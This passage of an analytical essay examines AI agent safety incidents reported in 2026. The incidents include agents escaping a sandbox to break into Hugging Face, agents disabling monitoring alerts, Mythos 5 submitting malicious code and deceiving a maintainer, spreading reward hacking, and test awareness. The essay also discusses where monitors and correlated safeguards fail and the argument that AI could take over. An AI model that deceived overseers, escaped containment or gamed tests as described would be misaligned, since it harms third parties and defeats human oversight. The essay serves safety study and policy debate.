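| Agents' willingness only | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |

A company that cared only about breakouts could improve either containment or alignment, whichever was cheaper. In that narrow sense, containment can substitute for alignment. But giving agents better aims doesn't stop hackers. Isolation doesn't prevent the problems in the last column either, because a useful agent needs some access. The first message board belongs in that column, since the agents built it with a login that OpenAI had given them.

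The break-in therefore supports skeptics who say that agent safety is worth funding whatever one thinks about extinction. Hugging Face would have benefited from a better sandbox at OpenAI even if no AI ever threatens humanity. The break-in gives much less support to cutting research on what agents are trying to do in order to fund the sandbox. The two kinds of work also depend on each other. OpenAI's agents were already looking for ways around their restrictions in May, and a security team that had understood this could have built a stronger sandbox. Containment also lets researchers study bad behavior before it hurts anyone.

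### OpenAI's four-part plan

OpenAI's response doesn't choose between the two explanations. Its plan has four parts:

1. **Security and containment.** OpenAI is restricting network access, running risky code in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, and isolating or replacing shared services. It will also use its own models to search for weaknesses.
2. **Monitoring.** Automated monitors will read agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.
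3. **Alignment.** OpenAI is adding training against unauthorized access and against exploiting weaknesses in how it grades tasks. It will test internal models for misalignment even if it never plans to release them, and intervene in training when bad behavior passes set thresholds.
4. **Incident response.** New rules will define which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, which teams have to be involved, and who can stop a test.

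The containment measures address most of Horatau's criticisms, and outsiders could check many of them if OpenAI gave them access. The alignment measures are harder to assess. OpenAI's report doesn't give the thresholds at which the company would intervene, and a model that stops cheating on known tests may still cheat on others, as Anthropic found when it trained a model on close copies of its blackmail test.

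The 30-minute rule may prove to be the most useful change. In June, OpenAI had an alert, an accurate explanation of where the activity came from, and people with the authority to advise on stopping it, but they treated the activity as part of a hacking test. OpenAI now says such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Under the new rule, staff who are unsure must pause the test while they find out.

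## Do safeguards against ordinary failures work against an agent with its own aims?

OpenAI's plan combines old security measures, such as network isolation and alerts, with training meant to change what its agents try to do. How far a company can rely on the old measures alone depends on what it expects to go wrong.

### Faults, attackers and disobedient agents

Random faults don't adapt to safeguards. If an agent sends one email in a thousand to the wrong customer, a check that catches most such mistakes today will probably catch most of them next month, and the company can measure how many. An outside attacker adapts by trying again until something works, so a system's weakest point matters more than its average performance. But the attacker starts without inside access, and often can only send an email for the agent to read. An agent that works against its instructions already has the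 access its job requires, and it writes many of the records that people use to supervise it.

Suppose the email assistant sends a customer list to an outside address. It may have confused two addresses, obeyed a stranger's hidden instruction, or decided on its own that the list should leave the company. A rule that blocks unapproved addresses would stop the email in all three cases. A trial run on 1,000 ordinary messages is less dependable. It would probably reveal the confusion, but it would reveal the weakness to hidden instructions only if the testers had included some, and it might miss an agent that recognized the trial and behaved well until it ended.

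| Safeguard | Random fault | Outside attacker | Agent working against its instructions | What it assumes about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Confines the damage | Limits what a hijacked agent can reach | Works until the agent can get out | It is worse at finding flaws than the builders are at closing them |
| Least privilege | Confines the damage | Limits what a hijacked agent can do | Leaves it free to misuse the access it needs | It can't obtain more access than people gave it |
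| Review before an action | Catches mistakes a reviewer can recognize | Catches actions that don't fit the request | Weak if the reviewer relies on the agent's own account | Its work is understandable and honestly presented |
| Monitoring | Shows what went wrong, often in time to undo it | Picks up repeated attempts | Works while the records are complete and someone acts on them | It doesn't interfere with the records or the alerts |
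| Reliability testing | Measures the failure rate directly | Helps only if the tests include attacks | Says little about hidden aims | It behaves the same in tests as in use |

Sandboxing and least privilege depend mainly on what an agent can do, while the other three safeguards also depend on how honestly it behaves. This supports Timothy B. Lee's preference for restricting access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has reached a similar view about its own work. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) holds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model in it behaves as expected.

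But an ordinary fault can remove that protection. Anthropic found four incidents in which an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. After that random fault, safety depended on how Claude behaved. A company that plans for each threat separately will miss combinations like this one.

### When three checks are little better than one

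Companies usually respond to doubts about any single safeguard by adding more. This works very well if the safeguards fail independently. For example, if three independent checks each miss 10% of an agent's bad actions, all three will miss about one bad action in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

The result is very different if the checks share a blind spot. Let *s* be the share of bad actions that none of the three can recognize, and let *r* be each check's miss rate on the rest, where the checks do fail independently. Each check still misses 10% overall, so *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* = 0.1. All three miss

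*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*³.

| Share of bad actions in the shared blind spot | Missed by each check | Missed by all three | Unnoticed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% | 50 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 100 |

A blind spot of only 1% makes the three checks about eleven times worse than they appear. At 10%, the second and third checks add nothing. Testing each check separately would not reveal this, because the individual results (second column) are the same in every row.

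Chance determines how many ordinary faults fall in the checks' shared blind spot, and a company can estimate the number by running all the checks on the same set of errors. An agent with its own aim might learn which actions people question and avoid those. Its bad actions would then be concentrated in the blind spot, and the 10% miss rate that the company measured on ordinary errors would no longer hold even for one check. If 80% of its bad actions fell there, three checks together would miss at least 80% of them.

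Two safeguards can miss some of the same failures even when the agent has no aims of its own. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed. At their overall rate they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the software were evidently harder than average for people too.

The natural remedy is to combine checks that work in different ways, such as a network rule, a person and a model from another developer. *Returning to ARC*, a post on alignment research, expects this to help only until people can no longer recognize malicious behavior even when it is pointed out to them. Monitoring should then break down, with failures "highly correlated across different methods". The post concedes that nobody knows when this would happen. People can still recognize bad actions by today's agents, so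 adding different kinds of checks is worth the money.

Failures can also become correlated because agents copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The agent could report the test or cheat by writing code tailored to it, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. At those rates, about one agent in a team of 16 would cheat at the start, and about 14 of the other 15 would cheat after seeing that submission accepted.

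Rejecting the cheat helped less than one would expect. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record). In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater per network, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

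These numbers probably overstate how easily cheating spreads. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, about 80% of the agents ran on a single model, and every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass. No agent in the networks cheated on its second problem. The model also matters a great deal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Still, a company can't treat a thousand agents with a shared record as a thousand independent trials. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. But in the teams, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterward, so a check that catches bad work only after other agents have read it may come too late.

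### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which it began for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly and knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's system cards), and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, so the list is more relevant to ordinary work than the blackmail experiments are.

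METR graded every incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Each grade reflects how much oversight would have caught or stopped the agent. The scale runs from staying within the task to resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent combined overreach with deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if companies had applied it.

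This is good evidence for takeover skeptics. Agents were already disobeying and deceiving people, and ordinary safeguards were enough to expose them. But the list can include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. If an agent had successfully erased the evidence, the incident would probably be missing, so METR's way of collecting cases partly explains why it found none. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. The figure of 25 out of 44 is also not a rate, because METR picked the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions from its own tests.

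The finding may also be going out of date. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI made a disclosure in October about its own agents. While doing two coding tasks, they had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion of the Frontier Risk Report is that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR thought the agents were far from able to keep one running if people made a determined effort to shut it down. The Hugging Face case is consistent with this, because OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing. In both cases, the weak point is how long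 people take to notice what the agents are doing.

### What Mythos 5 judged and what it did

Agents may also act against limits that they can state correctly. The clearest example is a cybersecurity test that AISI ran 122 times across seven models between July 25 and July 28, 2026. The agents had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against dangerous hacking and deliberately left internet access on. Willison was surprised that it used no network sandbox. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, caused most of the trouble. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and tried to deceive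 the maintainer into accepting it.

Ordinary safeguards stopped an agent that went rogue in a test by AISI, the UK's AI watchdog. Shivam (2026) reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that a human reviewer rejected the agent's code, and that AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Neither needed to know anything about the agent's aims. But the reviewer was an outsider who had not agreed to be part of AISI's defenses, and a less careful reviewer might have accepted the code.

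In the original run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it believed this, the failure looks like an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their working record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With each version, they let the model continue its task for up to 50 steps and, separately, asked it directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

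With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it continued the task. With 16 clarifications, it attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section saying not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The drop from 25 runs to three is large, and it supports engineers' advice to set clear, explicit limits. But three in 25 is still far too many for a prohibition a company means to rely on. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such instructions usually appear in the user's request or the system's standing instructions, where a model might give them more weight than in a summary.

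Mythos 5 was not the only model with this gap. Of the seven models compared, all but Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a separate set of replays by Anthropic, in which Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

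The gap is a problem for anyone who tests a model by asking it questions, since correct answers evidently don't guarantee correct conduct. Review by a second model may work better. A separate copy of Mythos 5, given the clarified facts and asked directly, would often have objected to the attack. But Järviniemi and colleagues didn't test such a reviewer, and it would have needed those facts. With fewer clarifications, Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and gave poor reasons. For instance, it inferred from a file meant for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

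The researchers counted 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning. It makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may accept the agent's justification. Anthropic judged that one of its monitors would probably have missed another incident for this reason. Reviewing finished work has a similar weakness. Redwood Research reports that AI write-ups sometimes convince reviewers that the agent did work it never did, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating.

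To find out how common the behavior was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model that was failing a cybersecurity challenge could attack an uninvolved third party. They ran each scenario two to five times per model.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
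| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for Opus 5.5 in the table is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might go ahead if the job were easier or if it were more capable.

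The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 looks very large, but the newer models also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behavior rather than better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on a real network.

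None of this shows an agent with a long-term plan. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably motivated by finishing its assigned task, though they find that hard to establish. In the earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. There is strong evidence that agents break limits to complete their tasks, but much weaker evidence that they pursue goals of their own. The difference matters less for safeguards, because an agent determined to finish a task can test a sandbox just as persistently as one with a secret aim, though it has less reason to hide afterward.

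### How far better training carries over

If safeguards depend on an agent's honesty, developers can try to train it to be honest. This works only if the agent is also honest in situations the training didn't cover.

Kutasov and colleagues got both results in the same project, when they trained a model on advice to people facing ethical dilemmas and, separately, on close copies of the blackmail test. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a secondhand summary, gives some of the numbers. Training on good responses to test-like cases cut the rate of bad behavior from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also explained the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%. Three million tokens of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. Since the advice was less like the test, this suggests that the model had learned something more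 general than how to pass it.

As *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out, narrow training also makes a test less useful as a warning, because training on cases that resemble the test improves the score while behavior elsewhere stays the same. The table of three threats relies on the assumption that a company can at least measure failures in testing, but a developer that trains on its own tests gradually loses that ability.

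Kutasov and colleagues had also improved behavior with documents about how Claude should act and stories of AIs behaving well, but OpenAI had less success with a similar approach. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on a model that OpenAI trained on documents about aligned AI partway through its development. On realistic tests of chat and agent work, the model scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI presents these as early negative results for one model and remains hopeful about other versions of the method.

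Training that carries over unevenly may also explain why Mythos 5 gave the right answer to a direct question and then did the wrong thing in the middle of a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training produced both behaviors, by teaching the model good answers while rewarding it for finishing tasks, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to be sure. Training can clearly make agents better, but nobody can yet reliably predict which situations the improvement will extend to, so that improvement is a poor reason to relax the other safeguards.

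### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would accept most of this evidence and still think it misses the main danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide the future into "before" and "after" an AI system becomes strong enough that it would succeed if it tried to take over. Before that point, people can study AI systems' failures and correct them because the systems are too weak to take over. Every test of a safety method has to take place before that point, but the method has to work after it.

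The argument depends on three claims, which are weaker than the claim that every safeguard will fail. First, a system strong enough to take over will differ from the systems people tested, if only because it has options that the weaker ones lacked. Second, some methods that worked on the weaker systems will therefore fail on it. Third, people won't be able to recover from that failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair in flight.

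The comparison is helpful partly because many probes work on the first attempt, since engineers understand the physics well enough to predict how a probe will behave in conditions they can't fully reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody understands AI systems that way, because developers grow them through training instead of designing each part. The evidence that training generalizes poorly supports them. A developer that can't predict whether good behavior in a question-and-answer test will carry over to a long coding task has little basis for predicting how a far more capable system will behave.

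The reply is that there may be no single launch. Each generation of models is only somewhat more capable than the last, and it gives developers evidence and time to correct mistakes before the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous behavior to appear while agents are still bad at it, and Kasirzadeh makes the same case from the history of aircraft safety. The events of 2026 fit this quite well. AISI's agents attempted something serious, people caught them, and within months AISI had tightened its sandboxing and monitoring and published what it learned about the models. Leaving a sandbox also wouldn't be enough to take an agent from "before" to "after", because the agent would still have to withstand everyone trying to stop it.

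That reply depends on people noticing each failure, surviving it, and finishing the correction before the next generation of models arrives. People have clearly survived the failures so far. They noticed METR's 44 incidents, largely because an incident had to be noticed to be counted, but at OpenAI they noticed only after a delay. It is doubtful that they finish correcting failures in time. In AISI's scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks rose across three OpenAI models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. If each generation corrected the faults of the last one, the rate should have fallen, although Astra's figure is uncertain because the model was aware of the simulation. The rate did fall for Anthropic's newest models.

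If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, results on existing systems may keep improving while providing little evidence about the first system that could take over. Visible misbehavior could even become rarer as models get better at recognizing tests. If their critics are right, failures should become more serious in small steps, each visible before the next. Corrections should carry over at least partly to new models, and serious incidents in real use should become rarer relative to the amount of work agents do.

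A fall in misbehavior on tests is consistent with both views, so the excellent scores of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are weaker evidence than they look. A fall in misbehavior in real use, among models that showed no sign of suspecting a test, would support the critics, as would an audit that could detect a hidden aim without relying on the model to reveal it. Evidence that newer models behave well mainly when they suspect a test would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Järviniemi and colleagues already see enough test awareness in the newer Claude models that they can't rule this out.

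## Has attention moved away from loss of control?

Some existential-risk researchers fear that reliability and security work is drawing money, staff and access to models away from the study of loss of control. Researchers need all three to find out whether newer models behave well only when they detect signs of a test.

Interest in reliability and security has diverted effort from loss of control if total effort on loss of control would now be higher had that interest been weaker. A fall in loss of control's share of AI safety work isn't enough to show this, because the field as a whole may have grown. Suppose funders spend $100 million on AI safety, including $60 million on loss of control, and two years later spend $300 million, including $120 million on loss of control. The share has fallen from 60% to 40%, but the amount has doubled.

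Even if spending on loss-of-control research doubled, reliability work may still have diverted money from it. If $80 million of the new reliability money came from donors who would otherwise have funded alignment research, spending on loss of control could have reached $200 million instead of $120 million. If the money came from companies that only wanted their email agents to work, none of it was diverted. No single figure can settle the question, because the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise, but the evidence can show whether effort on loss of control rose or fell, and sometimes why.

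### Funding

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders. Its figures total about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, some grants may appear twice, and two funders have no figure for 2025, so the real growth may be smaller. The funders have quite different aims, as these four show.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it mainly funds |
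|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Work on catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Resilience to biological and cyber threats, safety of AI models, AI's effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly reducing existential risk from AI |

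The OpenAI Foundation is the funder most likely to lower loss of control's share of funding, because model safety is the only part of its work that clearly overlaps with loss of control. By November it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. Even without the foundation, the expected total for 2026 is almost three times the 2025 figure.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking gives a narrower count, covering technical safety, security and building up the field. By that count, it committed $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It doesn't give a separate total for loss of control. But it has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and its staff recommended more than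 $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. Together, these two grants equal about two-thirds of the 2025 total. If loss of control received less than that in 2025, these grants alone would show that commitments to it have grown, though the money will take several years to spend.

The Princeton reliability study comes closest to a direct case of diversion. Rabanser and colleagues thank Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences for supporting the research, which leaves out value alignment, but don't say how much they received. The grant probably didn't take anyone away from studying hidden aims, since two of the researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, favor controls outside the model over alignment research. But the money might otherwise have gone to someone who studies hidden aims.

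However, Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its work more than money does. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, predicts that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, or more than $600,000 a week over 50 working weeks. A grantmaker who spent a week on a reliability proposal would therefore delay about that much in other grants, however much money was available. Although recruiters have reason to make the job sound important, the mechanism is plausible. One study would make little difference to a budget of $1 billion, but a large reliability program that occupied several grantmakers could make much more.

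### Researchers and research

In September 2026, two safety researchers who feared loss of control explained why they had left leading AI companies for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton warns that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Indian Express's *‘We need more time’* (2026), he plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether current remedies are good enough.

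Both people already worked on safety, so their moves added nobody to the field, and two people can't establish a trend. Benton's reasons are more informative. He wants stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, minimum standards for companies' safety plans, and independent assessments of whether companies meet them. Many skeptics want the same things, but Benton wants them because a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. A count of people calling for incident reporting would therefore include some of those most worried about extinction, and their support wouldn't show that attention has moved away from loss of control.

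Figures on research output have the same problem. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history posted on LessWrong, counts preprints on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), which rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Some of this work could help detect a model's hidden aims, but it has many other uses. The literature review in "AI Safety for Everyone" doesn't cover the recent trend because its search ended in 2023.

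Some research closely tied to the extinction argument did shrink. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, declined after 2021. In 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from technical research to communications and policy. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team that year, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. But interest in reliability doesn't seem to have caused any of this. According to the history, agent foundations declined because donors stopped finding abstract theory convincing once large language models were available to study. The Superalignment team ended after its two leaders left.

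Shares of the events recorded in the history can also mislead. Foundational and strategic work fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the 67% is six of only nine events. The later period has many more events in total, partly because the field grew and partly because records of recent events are easier to find.

### The renamed institutes

In February 2025, the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The same year, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *A genealogy of AI safety* presents these changes as a shift from safety to standards and security. The new names suggest that governments found those subjects easier to defend, but they don't show whether the institutes changed their research.

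The British institute has kept working on loss of control. Since the change, it has tested whether models would sabotage safety research and investigated why Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside its test. That investigation began with an ordinary security exercise. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests. Security tests of capable agents almost inevitably produce evidence about whether the agents stay within their limits. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that Manifund puts at more than £27 million, with backers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

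The case that attention has been diverted is stronger in the United States. Much of CAISI's known work on agents concerns security, including the prompt-injection benchmark it helped build. But CAISI also still works on loss of control. It works with two US research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, on a program called AI Forge, which pays for university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance through one-year awards of about $1.5 million each. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also asked about misaligned objectives in its request for information on agent security. Whether the change of name reduced this work depends on how many people did it before 2025 and how many do it now.

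### Laws and bills

After the Hugging Face break-in, a commenter on LessWrong argued that a frightening incident helps reduce existential risk only if someone has already explained that risk to officials. Otherwise, the commenter worried, "we'll regulate cyber rather than loss of control".

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the main state laws on frontier AI. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes their shared framework, which includes published safety plans, reports on models, reports on the risks of using models internally, incident reporting, and definitions of catastrophic risk. A regulator could thus learn of both a hacker's theft and an agent's escape through incident reports. The reports on internal use may matter more for loss of control, because most of the agents in the break-in ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

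But an incident report might be accurate and still describe only the insecure package service and the stolen credentials. The regulator would learn how the agents got out, but not that some of them had recognized the attack as unauthorized. So how well such laws deal with loss of control depends partly on what regulators ask companies to report.

Members of Congress introduced two bills after the break-in. The FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would create a federal version of the state framework and add a power to order emergency shutdowns. It would also permanently override state rules and give enforcement to a new Commerce Department official instead of CAISI. Mowshowitz, who hadn't read the whole bill, says that it doesn't require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level.

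The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI providers to be able to shut down a model, or cut off customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis. Lieu's announcement mentions the Hugging Face break-in and describes the problem as a model that has "gone rogue". The bill is clearly about loss of control, but it is narrow. It exempts models that anyone can download, which nobody can shut down remotely. It also wouldn't have helped much in July, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents but didn't know for several days that it needed to.

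Mandatory reporting comes closer to addressing that problem. In a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, calls for requiring companies to report "incidents and containment failures". If OpenAI had been required to report what it found in May and June, an outside official might have asked why the tests were continuing.

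The commenter's prediction therefore looks too pessimistic about what legislators would propose, though it may be more accurate about what interests them. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress soon after the incident became public, reporters asked him whether Hugging Face had come up, and he answered, "Not really."

METR's investigation of the break-in also focused on the part with an outside victim. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times that the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. The outside investigators didn't cover it. Existential-risk researchers worry about this kind of gap because an agent that controls its developer's computers may be able to interfere with oversight. But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, so the gap is better evidence of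 a company's control over access than of a preference for security research.

### What the public worries about

The best experiments on whether concern about one AI risk distracts from another tested the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, reports that participants remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings.

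This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of one danger must reduce fear of another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post about the result, argues that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. That conclusion goes further than the experiments. Participants were already very worried about immediate harms, and a familiar worry may be harder to displace than an abstract one. They could also rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, whereas a grantmaker who spends a week on one proposal can't spend it on another. Reading a few headlines is also quite different from working for years in a government office that receives reports only about data breaches.

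Researchers could test this directly by showing people stories about deleted databases and prompt injection, then measuring their concern about loss of control. They should also ask participants to divide a fixed research budget, and recruit some legislators and officials.

Talking about ordinary harms might bring more people into the debate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. But someone who joins a campaign about jobs may never become interested in hidden aims in AI systems, so a larger movement doesn't guarantee more work on loss of control.

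Extinction was also getting plenty of attention by September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that the post had more than 115 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Views don't measure lasting interest or political action, but a post about extinction could hardly have reached so many people if security stories had displaced the subject.

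### Concern inside the companies

Reliability and security engineers at AI companies work alongside people who study misalignment, so attention could shift away from loss of control there without outside funders noticing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

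According to Mills, the companies and researchers are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders think the control problem can be solved, while others want training to stop. They are arguing about loss of control in almost the same terms as existential-risk researchers. Working on safeguards evidently hasn't persuaded these employees that the larger problem has gone away.

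The report is limited evidence because its sources are anonymous, and people who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Employees' concern also doesn't show where a company directs its effort. Several employees said their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profits first. If so, a company could have many worried employees and still assign most of them to making its products more dependable. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

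Keeping the strongest models internal would also make public measures of reliability less informative. Princeton can't run the tests it uses on publicly available models on a model that works only inside the company that trained it, where it might help build the next one. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Customers could then see agents keep improving while outsiders couldn't examine the systems most relevant to loss of control, even if the companies' own spending on alignment kept growing.

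### What the figures leave out

Total effort on loss of control has very probably grown since 2024. Funding is the clearest evidence, because two alignment and control grants are so large compared with the whole 2025 portfolio. The public warnings, the British institute's research and the debate inside the companies are also consistent with growth. The evidence that attention has been diverted is weaker, and most of it has another explanation.

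Spending could still be growing more slowly than it would have if no one had cared about prompt injection. Coefficient Giving's reasons for expanding are faster AI progress, shorter forecasts and the prospect of new donors, all of which would have raised spending either way. A source also told Axios that the break-in started a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling safely. In that case, a security failure drew attention to loss of control, so the two subjects can't be treated simply as rivals for the same attention. Bigger budgets also don't refute Wei Dai's argument, which is about when companies release their systems.

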